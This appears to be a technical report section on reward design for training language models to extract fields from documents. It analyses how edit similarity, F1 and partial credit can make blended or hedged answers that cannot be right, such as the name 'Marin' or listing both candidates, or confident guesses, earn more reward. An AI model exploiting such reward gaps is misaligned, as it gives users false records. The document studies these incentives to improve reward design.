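Token F1 compares words instead of characters. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) defines it as F1 over the two texts' sets of words, after putting both texts in lower case and removing punctuation. "Kandahar province" against "Kandahar" has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.67, while exact match would give it 0. But "Paktika province" against "Paktia province" scores 0.5 only because both contain the word "province". Without that word, "paktya" and "paktika" both score 0 against "paktia", because token F1 gives no credit for a word that is spelled differently.

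Token F1 suits longer values in which no single word decides the meaning. It works less well for event descriptions, where "three Taliban killed" scores 0.67 against "three Taliban captured". *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026), a benchmark for extracting fields from noisy text, reports both token F1 and exact match, so readers can see how much of a score comes from partly right values.

Embedding similarity can give credit for "assault" as a rewording of "attack", which edit similarity and token F1 cannot. But it may also give credit for a wrong name, because the names of two different provinces may have similar embeddings, as may "Haqqani" and "Taliban".

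A judging model can apply rules that are hard to write as code. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), which evaluates extraction from clinical trial plans, instructs its judge to treat "Merck & Co., Inc." as "Merck" and "age >= 60" as "Age 60 or older". It also instructs the judge to treat "10.000" as "10", which would be a thousandfold error in a German document, where "10.000" means ten thousand. With the final instructions, the judge's scores had a mean absolute error below 0.07 against expert scores. The evaluators had refined the instructions on only 35 scored pairs, so the error on new material may be larger.

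Judging also takes many model calls during training. With 64 rollouts and five fields, one press release needs 320 comparisons. *SCRIBES* (2025), which trains models to write programs that extract data from web pages, replaced a judged F1 with a string-similarity F1 to avoid these calls. Earlier work had found that the judged version agreed with people 95 per cent of the time, but that figure does not apply to the string-similarity version.

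Some judges can grade an answer as partially correct. In *From archive to resource* (2026), which evaluates extraction from old study reports, the judge gives this grade to "Oral" when the curated value is "Oral Gavage" (delivery through a tube into the stomach). Edit similarity scores "Oral", which is true but less specific, below "Paktika", which is false. "Oral" gets only 0.36 because it lacks seven of the curated value's eleven characters.

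### Half credit in the Message Understanding Conferences

Evaluators of extraction systems gave half credit long before anyone trained language models on such scores. The Message Understanding Conferences tested systems that filled in templates from news reports and other texts. *MUC-4 Evaluation Metrics* (Chinchor, 1992) describes the rules for the fourth conference, which were stricter than those for the third. *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics*, by Chinchor and Sundheim, explains how a program at the fifth conference, in 1993, compared each template with an answer key written by people and classed every value as correct, partial, incorrect, missing or spurious. "Partial" meant a near match, and "spurious" meant a value for a slot that the key left blank.

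A partial value counted as half right and half wrong:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct} + \tfrac12\,\text{partial}}{\text{values expected}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct} + \tfrac12\,\text{partial}}{\text{values given}}$$

$$\text{error} = \frac{\text{incorrect} + \tfrac12\,\text{partial} + \text{missing} + \text{spurious}}{\text{correct} + \text{partial} + \text{incorrect} + \text{missing} + \text{spurious}}$$

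In one of their examples, a system has 10 correct values, 10 partial, 25 incorrect and 10 spurious. Its error is (25 + 5 + 10)/55, or 73 per cent. The error would have been 82 per cent if the partial values had counted as wrong, and 64 per cent if they had counted as right.

Near matches were much rarer in the sample score report that Chinchor and Sundheim print. The answer key had 12,125 expected values, and only 149 answers counted as partial. These added 74.5 to a total of 10,662.5 errors, so the half-credit rule hardly affected the result. A human evaluator, prompted by the program, decided 85 of the 149. A person who knows that Paktya and Paktia are the same place can mark the answer correct, which an edit-similarity reward cannot do.

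These scores were used to evaluate finished systems, not to train them, but they could still influence what people built. Chinchor and Sundheim worried that earlier metrics had encouraged researchers to develop their systems too cautiously, and they hoped the new ones would direct attention to the sources of errors. They also gave no credit for slots that a system rightly left blank, because this would have favored immature systems, which tended to leave most slots blank. A developer who saw many half credits for confused names could decide to fix the confusion, whereas GRPO uses only the numerical reward.

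### Dates and amounts

One wrong digit in a date or an amount can matter more than several wrong letters in a name. One of Strick van Linschoten's examples has a gold date of 2011-02-20. If a model writes 2021-02-20, it is wrong by ten years but has an edit similarity of 0.90. If it writes 20/02/2011, the date is right, but the similarity is only 0.40, and ANLS would give it zero.

Canonicalisation works better here. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for business documents published in July, converts dates in eight formats to year, month and day, and requires an exact match. It treats dates with slashes as month first, the American convention, so it would convert a British "03/04/2011", meaning 3 April, to 4 March. The builder still has to know which convention a document follows.

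Edit similarity scores amounts just as badly. If the correct value is "1000", the answer "100" scores 0.75 although it is wrong by a factor of ten, and "1,000" scores only 0.80 although it is the same number. If a release reports 12 killed, the answers 13, 2 and 72 all score 0.5. *RMSWeb* (2026), which trains agents to use websites, rejects general string similarity for this reason. Buttons 18 and 19 have similar numbers but may do different things, and a web address with the wrong date can look almost identical to the right one. The paper's reward first checks that the type of action matches, then compares the fields that matter, using text similarity only within a field.

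Numeric tolerance judges an answer by its numerical distance from the gold value. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026), which collects measurements of solar cells from research papers, accepts most numbers within 1 per cent of it. This is reasonable for a measured voltage, but for the year 2011 it would allow an error of 20 years. The benchmark *ExtractBench* (2026) therefore sets the rule by type of field. It offers exact match for identification codes and counts, a tolerance of 0.1 per cent for amounts of money, and edit similarity where typing errors are acceptable. Even a tolerance of 0.1 per cent can accept a copying error, such as 48,205 for 48,250.

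A reward can also fall steadily with the size of the error. The training library Oumi includes a reward for counting letters in a word, which subtracts the difference between the model's count and the true count and adds 0.1 if the answer contains a readable number. If the true count is 12, an answer of 13 scores higher than 72. In a record with several fields, though, a wildly wrong number could lose so many points that the other fields no longer mattered. The code also treats a missing number as zero. If it were used to score the number killed, a model that left out the field would lose only the 0.1 on a release with no deaths.

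### Pass-or-fail tests instead of edit distance

The most explicit published case against edit distance as a reward comes from *olmOCR 2* (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, 2025), which describes an Allen Institute for AI model that turns images of pages into text. The researchers score each attempt with small pass-or-fail tests, which might check that a phrase appears, that a page number does not, that one passage comes before another, or that a table cell has the right neighbour. The main reward is the share of tests passed, so a page that passes four out of six earns 0.67.

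They give two reasons for this choice. First, some pages have several correct transcriptions. For example, a caption can go before or after the surrounding section. A test for the order of the main text treats both versions the same, but edit distance heavily penalises whichever one the reference does not use. Second, edit distance gives partial credit for serious mistakes, such as putting a caption in the middle of a passage. Both problems occur with formulas, because a formula can differ greatly from the reference as a string but look identical on the page, while one that is closer as a string can look wrong.

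This reward gives partial credit for passing some of the tests, but none for nearly passing one. A press-release scorer that requires an exact match in each field after canonicalisation works the same way. *TexOCR* (2026), which trains a model to turn pages into LaTeX code, adopted the idea by converting all nine of its quality measures into pass-or-fail tests.

Poznanski and colleagues generated 30,381 tests for 2,186 pages, about 14 per page. Their model's score on their own benchmark rose from 78.5 to 82.4, and its score on tables rose from 72.9 to 84.9. But the step that produced these gains also added synthetic pages and averaged the weights of six trained models, and the benchmark uses the same kinds of test as the reward. They did not train a second model with edit distance as the reward, and leave that comparison to future work. The closest comparison in their results is with Infinity-Parser,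 a model of similar size whose reward combines edit distance with paragraph counts and structure. Its builders report 82.5 on the same benchmark.

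## Theory: which answers earn the most expected credit

We can work out which answers a scoring rule favours without training a model. Suppose that the document leaves several gold values possible and that we know how likely each one is. The expected credit of an answer y is the average of its possible scores, weighted by those probabilities:

$$E(y) = \sum_g p(g)\,s(y, g)$$

The expected credit for answering y is E(y) = Σ p(g) s(y, g), where the sum runs over the possible gold values g, p(g) is the probability of each, and s(y, g) is the score for answering y when the gold value is g. Under exact match, E(y) is the probability that y is right, so the most probable value is the best answer. Under a graded reward, the best answer can be a different value, sometimes one that cannot be right.

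### When the document settles the value

Near-miss credit is easiest to defend when the document is unambiguous. If a release clearly names Paktia and the gold record matches, that value has a probability of 1, and an answer's expected credit is its similarity to "Paktia". Edit similarity is 1 only for an identical string, so the exact value is the only best answer, as it is under exact match. "Paktika" still earns 0.86, but a model that can read the release can earn full credit by writing "Paktia".

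The argument requires that only the exact value earns full marks. Rounding can break this condition, as it does in the ThinkJSON reward. The argument also requires that the model can find the value in the document. Smudged scans, vague wording and labelling rules the model has never seen leave more than one gold value possible.

### A name that cannot be right

Suppose a name on a scanned form is smudged and could be Karin, Maron or Marit, with equal probability. Any two of these names differ in two of their five letters, so giving one when another is correct scores 0.6.

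| Answer | Gold is Karin | Gold is Maron | Gold is Marit | Expected edit similarity | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karin | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.73 | 1/3 |
| Maron | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.73 | 1/3 |
| Marit | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.73 | 1/3 |
| Marin | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 |

"Marin" has the most common letter at each position, so it differs from each of the three names by one letter. It is certainly wrong, but no other string has a higher expected similarity.

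The advantage disappears once one of the names is more likely than the other two together. A candidate with probability p has an expected similarity of 0.6 + 0.4p, which passes 0.80 at p = 1/2. If the score depends only on the number of edits, the same limit applies to any set of strings. Let g be a value with probability above one half, and let x be a string d edits away from it. Answering x instead of g adds d edits when g is right and removes at most d when another value is right, so g is the better answer.

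But edit similarity divides by length, which removes the guarantee. Suppose a blurred report of a raid gives the number killed as either 12 or 21. The two strings have a similarity of 0, so the expected credit for answering 12 equals the probability that 12 is right. The answer "121" has three characters and is one deletion away from both, so it scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 whichever number is right. Even when 12 has a probability of 0.6, recording 121 deaths has a higher expected credit, although the raid killed at most 21 people.

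A stricter cut-off can make the problem worse. ANLS's cut-off of 0.5 doesn't change any score in the table, but if the scorer gave zero to any similarity below 0.7, each real candidate's expected score would drop to 0.33, while "Marin" would still get 0.80. Reserving part of the credit for an exact match works better. If a share w of the credit depends on an exact match and the rest on edit similarity, the real names in this example earn more expected credit than "Marin" when w is above 1/6. The share has to grow with the number of candidates, because each one is less likely to be right. With five equally likely names, each differing from "Marin" at a different position, w would have to exceed 0.375.

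Numeric tolerance has the same weakness. Suppose a blurred number is either 1,000 or 1,015, and the scorer accepts anything within 1 per cent. Answering 1,000 or 1,015 earns full credit only if that value is correct, but 1,007 is within 1 per cent of both, so it always earns full credit. If the score instead falls in proportion to the error, the best answer is a median of the possible values, and at least one of those values is always a median. If the score falls with the square of the error, the best answer is their mean, which may not appear anywhere in the document.

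### Median strings and minimum Bayes risk

*Pivot Selection for Median String Problem* (2020) defines the median string of a set as the string with the smallest total edit distance to its members. "Marin" is a median string of the three names, with a total of 3 edits, while each of the names has a total of 4. If the answer must come from the set, the best choice is called the set median, and here the three names tie. Finding a median string is NP-hard, a result that *On Complexity of 1-Center in Various Metrics* (2021) credits to de la Higuera and Casacuberta, so no known method solves every large case quickly. That difficulty does little to prevent the problem in extraction, where the candidates are often a few short names and a vote on each letter may be enough to find a median string.

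Researchers in text generation look for such central answers on purpose. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) defines minimum Bayes risk decoding as a method in which a program takes many samples from a language model and chooses the output with the lowest expected error. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) contrasts this with taking the most probable output, and argues that the central choice is more robust when the model's probabilities are inaccurate. In translation, a common use of the method, a sentence close to many good translations is often good too, but in extraction, a name close to three possible names may belong to nobody. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) describes a milder form of this problem, in which the chosen output represents the whole range of possibilities but is not the best answer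 for any one of them.

Decoding programs usually have a safeguard that training lacks. They search only a subset of all strings, as *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) explains, and that subset is often the model's own samples. If those samples contain only Karin, Maron and Marit, the program has to choose one of them. In reinforcement learning, the model can write any string. If it writes "Marin", an edit-similarity reward gives it 0.8 whichever of the three names is right.

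### Listing both candidates

Lists allow a different kind of hedge. Suppose a contract has one signatory, and two names on the page could be the right one, the likelier with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. If the model lists only the likelier name, F1 is 1 if the name is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the expected F1 is p. If it lists both, precision is 1/2 and recall is 1, so F1 is 2/3 whichever name is right. Listing both therefore gives a higher expected F1 when p is below 2/3, even though one of the names is certain to be false. The two-name list would earn nothing if the reward required an exact match for the whole list.

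The hedge gets longer with more candidates. If ten names are equally likely and only one is right, naming one has an expected F1 of 0.10. Listing all ten gives 2/11, or about 0.18, and no shorter list does better.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, found the general rule. To maximise F1, a system should list every item whose probability is at least half the best F1 it can achieve. A short calculation shows why. If T is the number of correct items listed, A the number of items in the gold record and C the number listed, then

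$$F_1 = \frac{2T}{A + C}$$

Adding an item that is right with probability s raises the numerator of F1 by 2s on average and the denominator by 1, so F1 rises if s is greater than half its current value. For the contract, the best F1 is 2/3 when p is below 2/3, so the threshold is 1/3. The less likely name's probability is above that threshold exactly when p is below 2/3.

The rule assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, so that items given a probability of 0.3 are right 30 per cent of the time. Lipton and colleagues also derive it for a large set of decisions scored together with one F1. It is exact for a single short list if the number of gold items is known, as with the contract, but it can fail if that number is uncertain. Suppose one name is certain to belong and a second belongs with probability 0.45. Leaving out the second name gives an expected F1 of 0.85, and including it gives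 0.82. The rule would set the threshold at half of 0.85, or 0.425, and wrongly include the name, because the correct threshold in this case is 0.5.

The rule sets the threshold at half the best achievable F1, so it is never above 0.5 and falls as the task gets harder. If the best achievable F1 is 0.4, the model should list every item that has at least a 20 per cent chance of being right. In the extreme case described by Lipton and colleagues, a classifier that cannot tell right items from wrong ones maximises its expected F1 by listing everything.

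They saw this happen when they assigned biomedical articles subject terms from a vocabulary of 26,853. They chose thresholds to maximise macro F1, the average of each term's F1. Their system assigned several rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. The best achievable F1 for "Platypus" was below 0.0005, so the threshold was even lower. They noticed no such oddities when they pooled all the decisions into one F1. An extraction reward that averages a separate F1 for each event type could likewise encourage a model to over-report the types it recognises worst.

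If the reward computes F1 separately for each record, whether a doubtful item is worth listing depends on how likely the other items in that record are to be correct. An item with a probability of 0.1 may be worth listing if every other item is even less certain. In a long list where the other items each have a probability of 0.5, the best expected F1 is about 2/3, and the item would need a probability above 1/3. The incentive to add doubtful items is therefore strongest in the records where the model's candidate items are least likely to be correct.

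### Right fields in wrong records

Giving credit field by field can also favour a record that cannot be right, even when each field earns credit only for an exact match. Suppose a news report describes an airstrike in Kandahar, a detention in Helmand and a detention in Zabul, but the gold record keeps only one of these incidents. The probabilities that the labeller chose each one are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, respectively. If the record has two fields, province and event type, the possible answers compare as follows.

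| Record | Expected share of fields right | Chance that the record is right |
|---|---|---|
| Kandahar, airstrike | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| Helmand, detention | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| Zabul, detention | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| Kandahar, detention | 0.50 | 0 |

Kandahar is the most likely province and detention is the most likely event type, so combining them earns the most expected credit. But the report describes no detention in Kandahar. *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* (2020) gives the general result for sets of yes-or-no labels. A system can maximise the expected share of correct labels using only the probability of each label, but to maximise the chance that the whole set is right, it has to choose the most probable combination, which depends on which labels tend to occur together.

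The two goals can also lead to different rankings of whole models. If a model gets each of five fields right 90 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five right in 0.9⁵ of its records, or 59 per cent. Another model might get every field right in 80 per cent of its records and every field wrong in the rest. Its field average is 80 per cent, so it earns less than the first model under a reward for the share of fields matched, but more under a binary reward. The second model is more useful to someone who needs complete records, especially if the bad ones are easy to spot, but the first is better for a researcher who needs only the provinces.

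If errors in different fields are not independent, 90 per cent accuracy in each of five fields can leave anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent of records fully right. The share is lowest when the errors fall in different records and highest when they fall in the same ones. The conflict also shrinks as accuracy rises, because the share of wrong records cannot exceed the sum of the fields' error rates. At 99 per cent accuracy in each of the five fields, at least 95 per cent of records are fully right. Similarly, *Multi-label classification* (2020) proves that when a model learns from examples, training for the label average also limits the error on whole sets, and that the limit is tighter when there are few labels.

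A binary reward also has drawbacks if the user cares about individual items. *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure maximizers* (2013) shows that aiming to get whole sets exactly right can leave a system far below the best achievable F-measure, the family of scores that includes F1. In the news example, the most probable whole record has the lowest expected share of correct fields of any answer in the table.

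### When a guess beats a blank

If a wrong value and a blank both score zero, a guess can only help. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that, whatever the probabilities, abstaining is never the best answer on any test that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". They argue that optimising models for such tests may encourage them to state falsehoods with confidence. For example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for the day and month of Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

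Near-miss credit makes such a guess much more rewarding. A made-up birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so its expected credit under exact match is 0.003. Under edit similarity, guessing "11-01" (11 January) earns at least 0.47 on average if the birthday is equally likely to be any day of the year. The hyphen always matches, the zero matches for every month from January to September, and the other digits sometimes match by chance.

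A penalty for wrong values can make a blank worthwhile. Suppose that a right value scores 1, a blank scores 0 and a wrong value scores −c. A guess that is right with probability p has an expected score of p − c(1 − p), which is positive when

$$p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

With a penalty of 1, the model should guess only if its answer is more likely right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues write the same rule in reverse. To make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence t, they set the penalty at t/(1 − t). (They list a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

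Their analysis does not distinguish between small and large errors, so it leaves out near-miss credit, which is simple to add. If a wrong guess earns an average credit of m for resemblance on top of its penalty, its net score is m − c, and guessing is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{c - m}{1 + c - m}$$

If m is at least as large as c, any guess with some chance of being right earns more expected credit than a blank. The table shows the probability of being right above which the model should guess.

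| Penalty for a wrong value | No near-miss credit | Average near-miss credit 0.5 | Average near-miss credit 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always guess | always guess | always guess |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | always guess | always guess |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Edit similarity gives Zabul 0.80 when the gold answer is Kabul. With a penalty of 1, a model that is only 20 per cent sure of Zabul, and otherwise expects Kabul, would still do better to write Zabul than to leave the field blank, though Kabul would be a better guess. To restore the threshold of 0.50, the builder would have to raise the penalty to 1.8.

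The threshold also shifts if a correct blank earns credit, as in the receipt reward of Wang and colleagues, with its 0.3 for a correct blank and −0.5 for an invented value. Let q be the probability that the gold field has a value, and σ the expected similarity of the model's guess if it does. Guessing is then better when

$$q > \frac{0.8}{0.8 + \sigma}$$

If a model is sure how to read the value but unsure whether the field should be filled in, it should write the value when q is above 0.44. If its guess has an expected similarity of only 0.5, q has to be above 0.62.

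F1 has no explicit penalty for wrong answers, but its threshold for guessing depends on the rest of the record. If four of five fields are right and the fifth is in doubt, leaving it blank gives an F1 of 0.89, so guessing raises expected F1 only if the guess has a probability of being right above 0.44. If only one of the other four values is right, the threshold drops to 0.11.

*Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* lets the designer decide how to weigh missing values against invented ones, and suggests punishing invented values more if they do more harm. In the formula above, c is the number of right values the designer would give up to avoid one false value. A database of deaths might need a high c, whereas a low one could be fine for a list of leads that someone will check by hand. But if the penalty is so high that a model's answers never reach the threshold,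 the model does best by leaving every field blank. Later experiments measure this trade-off between missing and invented fields.

Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the threshold in the instructions so that a model can adjust its answers. Otherwise a model tuned for one penalty will guess too often or too rarely under another. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for admitting ignorance. The exception, WildBench, grades answers from 1 to 10, but they think an answer with some false content could still score higher than "I don't know" under its instructions. So graded scores alone do not remove the incentive to guess.

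### Credit along the way and credit at the end

Reinforcement learning has a method for giving partial credit that does not change the best behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied tasks in which an agent moves from state to state and collects rewards. The designer assigns each state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds the following reward to every move from state s to state s′:

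$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, reduces the value of later rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and Ng and colleagues proved that adding F does not change which policies are best.

The problem it solves appears in an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). They rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles near the start. In a simplified version, Klassen subtracts 1 for every step and adds 3 for each step towards the goal. One step forward and one step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat this forever. Under a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, the step back loses the 3 that the step forward gained, so the loop earns nothing extra.

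With γ = 1, the added rewards along any path sum to the potential of the last state minus that of the first. All attempts start from the same state but may end in different ones. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that the guarantee therefore needs an end term that does not depend on the agent's actions, and the usual choice is a potential of zero in every final state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that without this condition, the leftover potential biases the total and can change the best policy.

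In extraction, each state is the text written so far, and the final state is the finished record. Suppose a fully correct record earns a reward of 1 and any other record 0, and the potential is 0.2 for each right field written so far. A model that gets four fields right and one wrong gains 0.8 along the way, but loses it when the record is finished and the potential returns to zero, so its total is 0. A model that gets all five fields right gains and loses 1.0 in the same way, but keeps the reward of 1 for a correct record.

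Ordinary partial credit lets the model keep the 0.8. That amounts to a final potential that depends on the answer, which the theorem excludes. The theorem also excludes near-miss credit on a finished value, such as 0.86 for Paktika. Making the credit temporary would not help a training method that uses only each rollout's total, like the form of GRPO described earlier, because temporary credits cancel out in the total.

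Ng and colleagues also proved that, conversely, any other added reward may change the best policy unless the designer makes further assumptions about the task. Under suitable assumptions, partial credit at the end can be harmless. For example, if the document determines every value and only the exact record earns full marks, the exact record remains the best answer.

### Whether training finds the best answer

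These results can matter even if a model never calculates expected credit. Among many documents that look alike to the model but have different gold values, the answer with the highest expected credit scores best on average, and training tends to favour such answers. A real model may still not learn to write "Marin". It would have to produce such blends in some of its rollouts, meet similar uncertainty often enough to learn from it, and carry the habit over to new names. An advantage of 0.80 over 0.73 may also be too small to stand out among the other differences between rollouts.

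Lipton and colleagues showed in a simulation that a threshold fitted to data can end up far from the theoretical optimum. They gave a classifier scores that carried no information about the right labels, so marking every example as positive was the best choice. They picked the threshold with the highest F1 on a million random examples, and repeated this 10,000 times for each of several label frequencies. The chosen thresholds marked almost everything as positive when positive labels were common, as the theory predicts, but usually marked almost nothing when positive labels were rare, because a lucky hit among very few positive answers can give a higher F1 on the sample than marking everything.

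There is also little theory on how fast a model learns, although faster learning is the main reason for offering partial credit. Bahrpeyma distinguishes whether an added reward keeps the same best policy from whether it makes that policy easier to learn, and finds that theory on the second question is limited and tied to particular constructions. If exact match gives too few successes to learn from, an edit-similarity reward could produce a better model even if its optimum for smudged names is wrong.

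## Theory: how training turns partial credit into changes in the model

Expected credit shows which answer scores highest on average, but GRPO compares each rollout only with the others for the same document. Training can therefore make a partly right record more or less likely, depending on how its score compares with those of the other rollouts.

### The same score can push either way

Suppose a model makes four attempts to extract five fields from a press release, and one attempt gets four fields right and scores 0.8. In the first group below, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.17, so the 0.8 attempt has an advantage of 0.3/0.17, or 1.73. In the second, the average is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.087, so the same attempt has an advantage of −1.73.

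| Scores of the four records | Advantage of the 0.8 record | Its advantage under a binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | +1.73 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.8 | −1.73 | −1.73 |

A binary reward gives the first group four zeros, so the model learns nothing from that group. It gives the second group 1, 1, 1 and 0, which produces the same update as the graded reward. Of these two groups, partial credit changes the update only for the one with no correct record.

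A record's advantage is positive if its score is higher than the average of the *other* records in its group. This follows from a proof in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) that subtracting the group's average gives the same advantages, up to a constant factor, as subtracting the average of the other rollouts.

The amount of partial credit therefore affects how long training keeps reinforcing an error. Suppose one record in a group of eight has a single error, and the other seven are either fully right or score 0. If the record with the error scores 0.8, GRPO reinforces it until six of the other seven are right. Under edit similarity, a record that has Paktika instead of Paktia scores 0.97, and GRPO reinforces it until all seven are right.

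This may help explain why the edit-distance reward did worse than the exact-string reward in Clay and colleagues' film-quotation experiment when the model started with a 14 per cent success rate. At that rate, a close misquotation could still score above its group's average under the edit-distance reward, whereas under the exact-string reward it would score below average in any group that contained a correct quotation.

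In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider it a flaw that a wrong answer can have a positive advantage just because the rest of its group is worse. They note that this is common early in training and on hard tasks. They instead subtract the higher of the group's average and a fixed threshold for correctness. With a threshold of 0.9, the records scoring 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 would get advantages of −0.1, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5 before any normalisation. Training would then push down the probability of all four, but would push the nearly right one down least.

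The threshold has to be below full marks, or a correct record would never get a positive advantage. The method also gives up the intended benefit of partial credit, since the model now learns only what to avoid from a group without a correct record. Garg and colleagues tested the method on models that judge solutions to coding and mathematics problems. Models trained with it on one subject did better on the other than models trained with GRPO, but this is little evidence about accuracy on the task a model was trained for.

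*GDEPO* (2026) shows that a fully correct output can also have a negative advantage when the reward includes points for something besides correctness. If three of four correct records earn an extra 0.5 for brevity, the fourth has an advantage of −1.73.

### Why a smaller credit may not mean a smaller push

A cautious designer might cut the credit for a misspelled province from 0.86 to 0.1. Suppose that one record in a group of four earns r and the other three earn nothing. The average is r/4 and the standard deviation is √3 r/4, so the advantage of the record with partial credit is

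$$A = \frac{r - r/4}{\sqrt{3}\,r/4} = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$$

The r cancels, so a credit of 0.01 has the same effect as one of 0.9. If all but one of the records in a group of G are tied, the advantage of the one that differs is √(G − 1) if its reward is higher and −√(G − 1) if it is lower. The size of this advantage is 2.65 for eight rollouts and 7.94 for 64.

The size of the credit matters when the group also contains a correct record. If the scores are 1, r, 0 and 0, the record with partial credit has an advantage of 0.77 when r is 0.8 and −0.24 when r is 0.2. Reducing the credit discourages the error here, but only because the model also produced a correct record in the same group.

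The cancellation can also penalize a wrong value heavily. If three records are perfect and the fourth has Paktika for Paktia, edit similarity gives them 1, 1, 1 and 0.97. The fourth has an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it were completely wrong. But when other records in the group contain larger errors, the difference of 0.03 has little effect. In a group scoring 1, 0.97, 0.6 and 0.4, the correct record has an advantage of 1.02 and the one with the wrong province has 0.90.

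In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. The advantage is then the reward minus the group's average.

| Scores | Record | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8 | +1.73 | +0.60 |
| 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1 | +1.73 | +0.08 |
| 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8 | +1.73 | +0.30 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.8 | 0.8 | −1.73 | −0.15 |
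| 1, 1, 1, 0.97 | 0.97 | −1.73 | −0.02 |

With Dr. GRPO, a smaller credit produces a smaller push but never changes its direction, so the objection of Garg and colleagues still applies. The last row shows a drawback of this method, which hardly discourages Paktika when it lowers a record's reward by only 0.03.

Liu, Chen and colleagues had another reason for the change, which was that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. *What Broke & Why* (2026) also says that GRPO emphasises these questions most, which is true of individual advantages but not of the whole update. Bay and Yearick show that with a binary reward, the strength of a group's update under GRPO is proportional to its standard deviation, which is largest when half the rollouts succeed. For a group of eight, the standard deviation is 0.33 with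 one success and 0.50 with four. Under Dr. GRPO, the strength is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, which is 0.11 with one success and 0.25 with four. The update for a group with one success is therefore 66 per cent as strong as for an evenly split group under GRPO, but only 44 per cent as strong under Dr. GRPO.

If an extractor rarely gets a whole record right, dropping the division therefore gives its few successes less weight relative to everything else. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with 6,000 artificial prompts, GRPO improved performance on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

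Dr. GRPO also stops dividing each rollout's update by its length. In the original method, that division gives a bad record padded with invented items a smaller update per token than a short bad one, which doesn't help if the aim is to discourage invention.

### Groups in which every score is the same

The model learns nothing from a group whose scores are all equal. With a binary reward and a probability p of getting the whole record right, this happens with probability

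$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The table applies this to a record of five fields and groups of eight. It assumes that errors are independent across fields and rollouts.

| Accuracy per field | Records fully right | Uniform groups, binary reward | Uniform groups, share of fields matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 78% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 17% | 23% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 99% | 95% | 67% | 67% |

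Credit across fields almost eliminates uniform groups for a weak model and makes little difference for a strong one. The many uniform groups in the last row are harmless because nearly all of their records are correct. Real models tend to repeat their mistakes on the same document, so both rewards would leave more uniform groups than the table shows. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44 per cent of groups of eight would be uniform under a binary reward on a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates.

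Partial credit is one of several remedies for uniform groups. DAPO discards these groups and samples more to replace them. At 50 per cent accuracy per field, filling a batch this way would take about four and a half times as many groups. Increasing the group size from eight rollouts to 64 also helps, cutting the share of uniform groups from 78 to 13 per cent, but it uses eight times as much compute per document.

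Partial credit can also create uniform groups later in training. Suppose that 99 per cent of a model's rollouts for a document make the same error and score 0.8, while one per cent are correct. About 92 per cent of groups of eight would then contain only rollouts with that error, and the model would learn nothing from them. A binary reward would be no better at that point, but partial credit may have helped make the error so common by reinforcing it while correct records were rare. But a record with one error also contains four correct fields, and reinforcing them makes the fully correct record easier to reach.

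In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) measured how often each of several rewards gave different scores to attempts at the same question. Their task was rewriting search queries, not extraction. They took eight rewrites per question from an untrained model and scored the same search results with each reward, so only the reward varied. They then trained a model with each reward.

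| Reward | Groups with any reward difference | Questions with the answer in the top three results after training |
|---|---|---|
| Binary: answer found or not | 6.5% | 67.96% |
| Single retrieval metric, in steps | 17.5% | 68.54% |
| Composite of retrieval measures | 41.4% | 71.94% |
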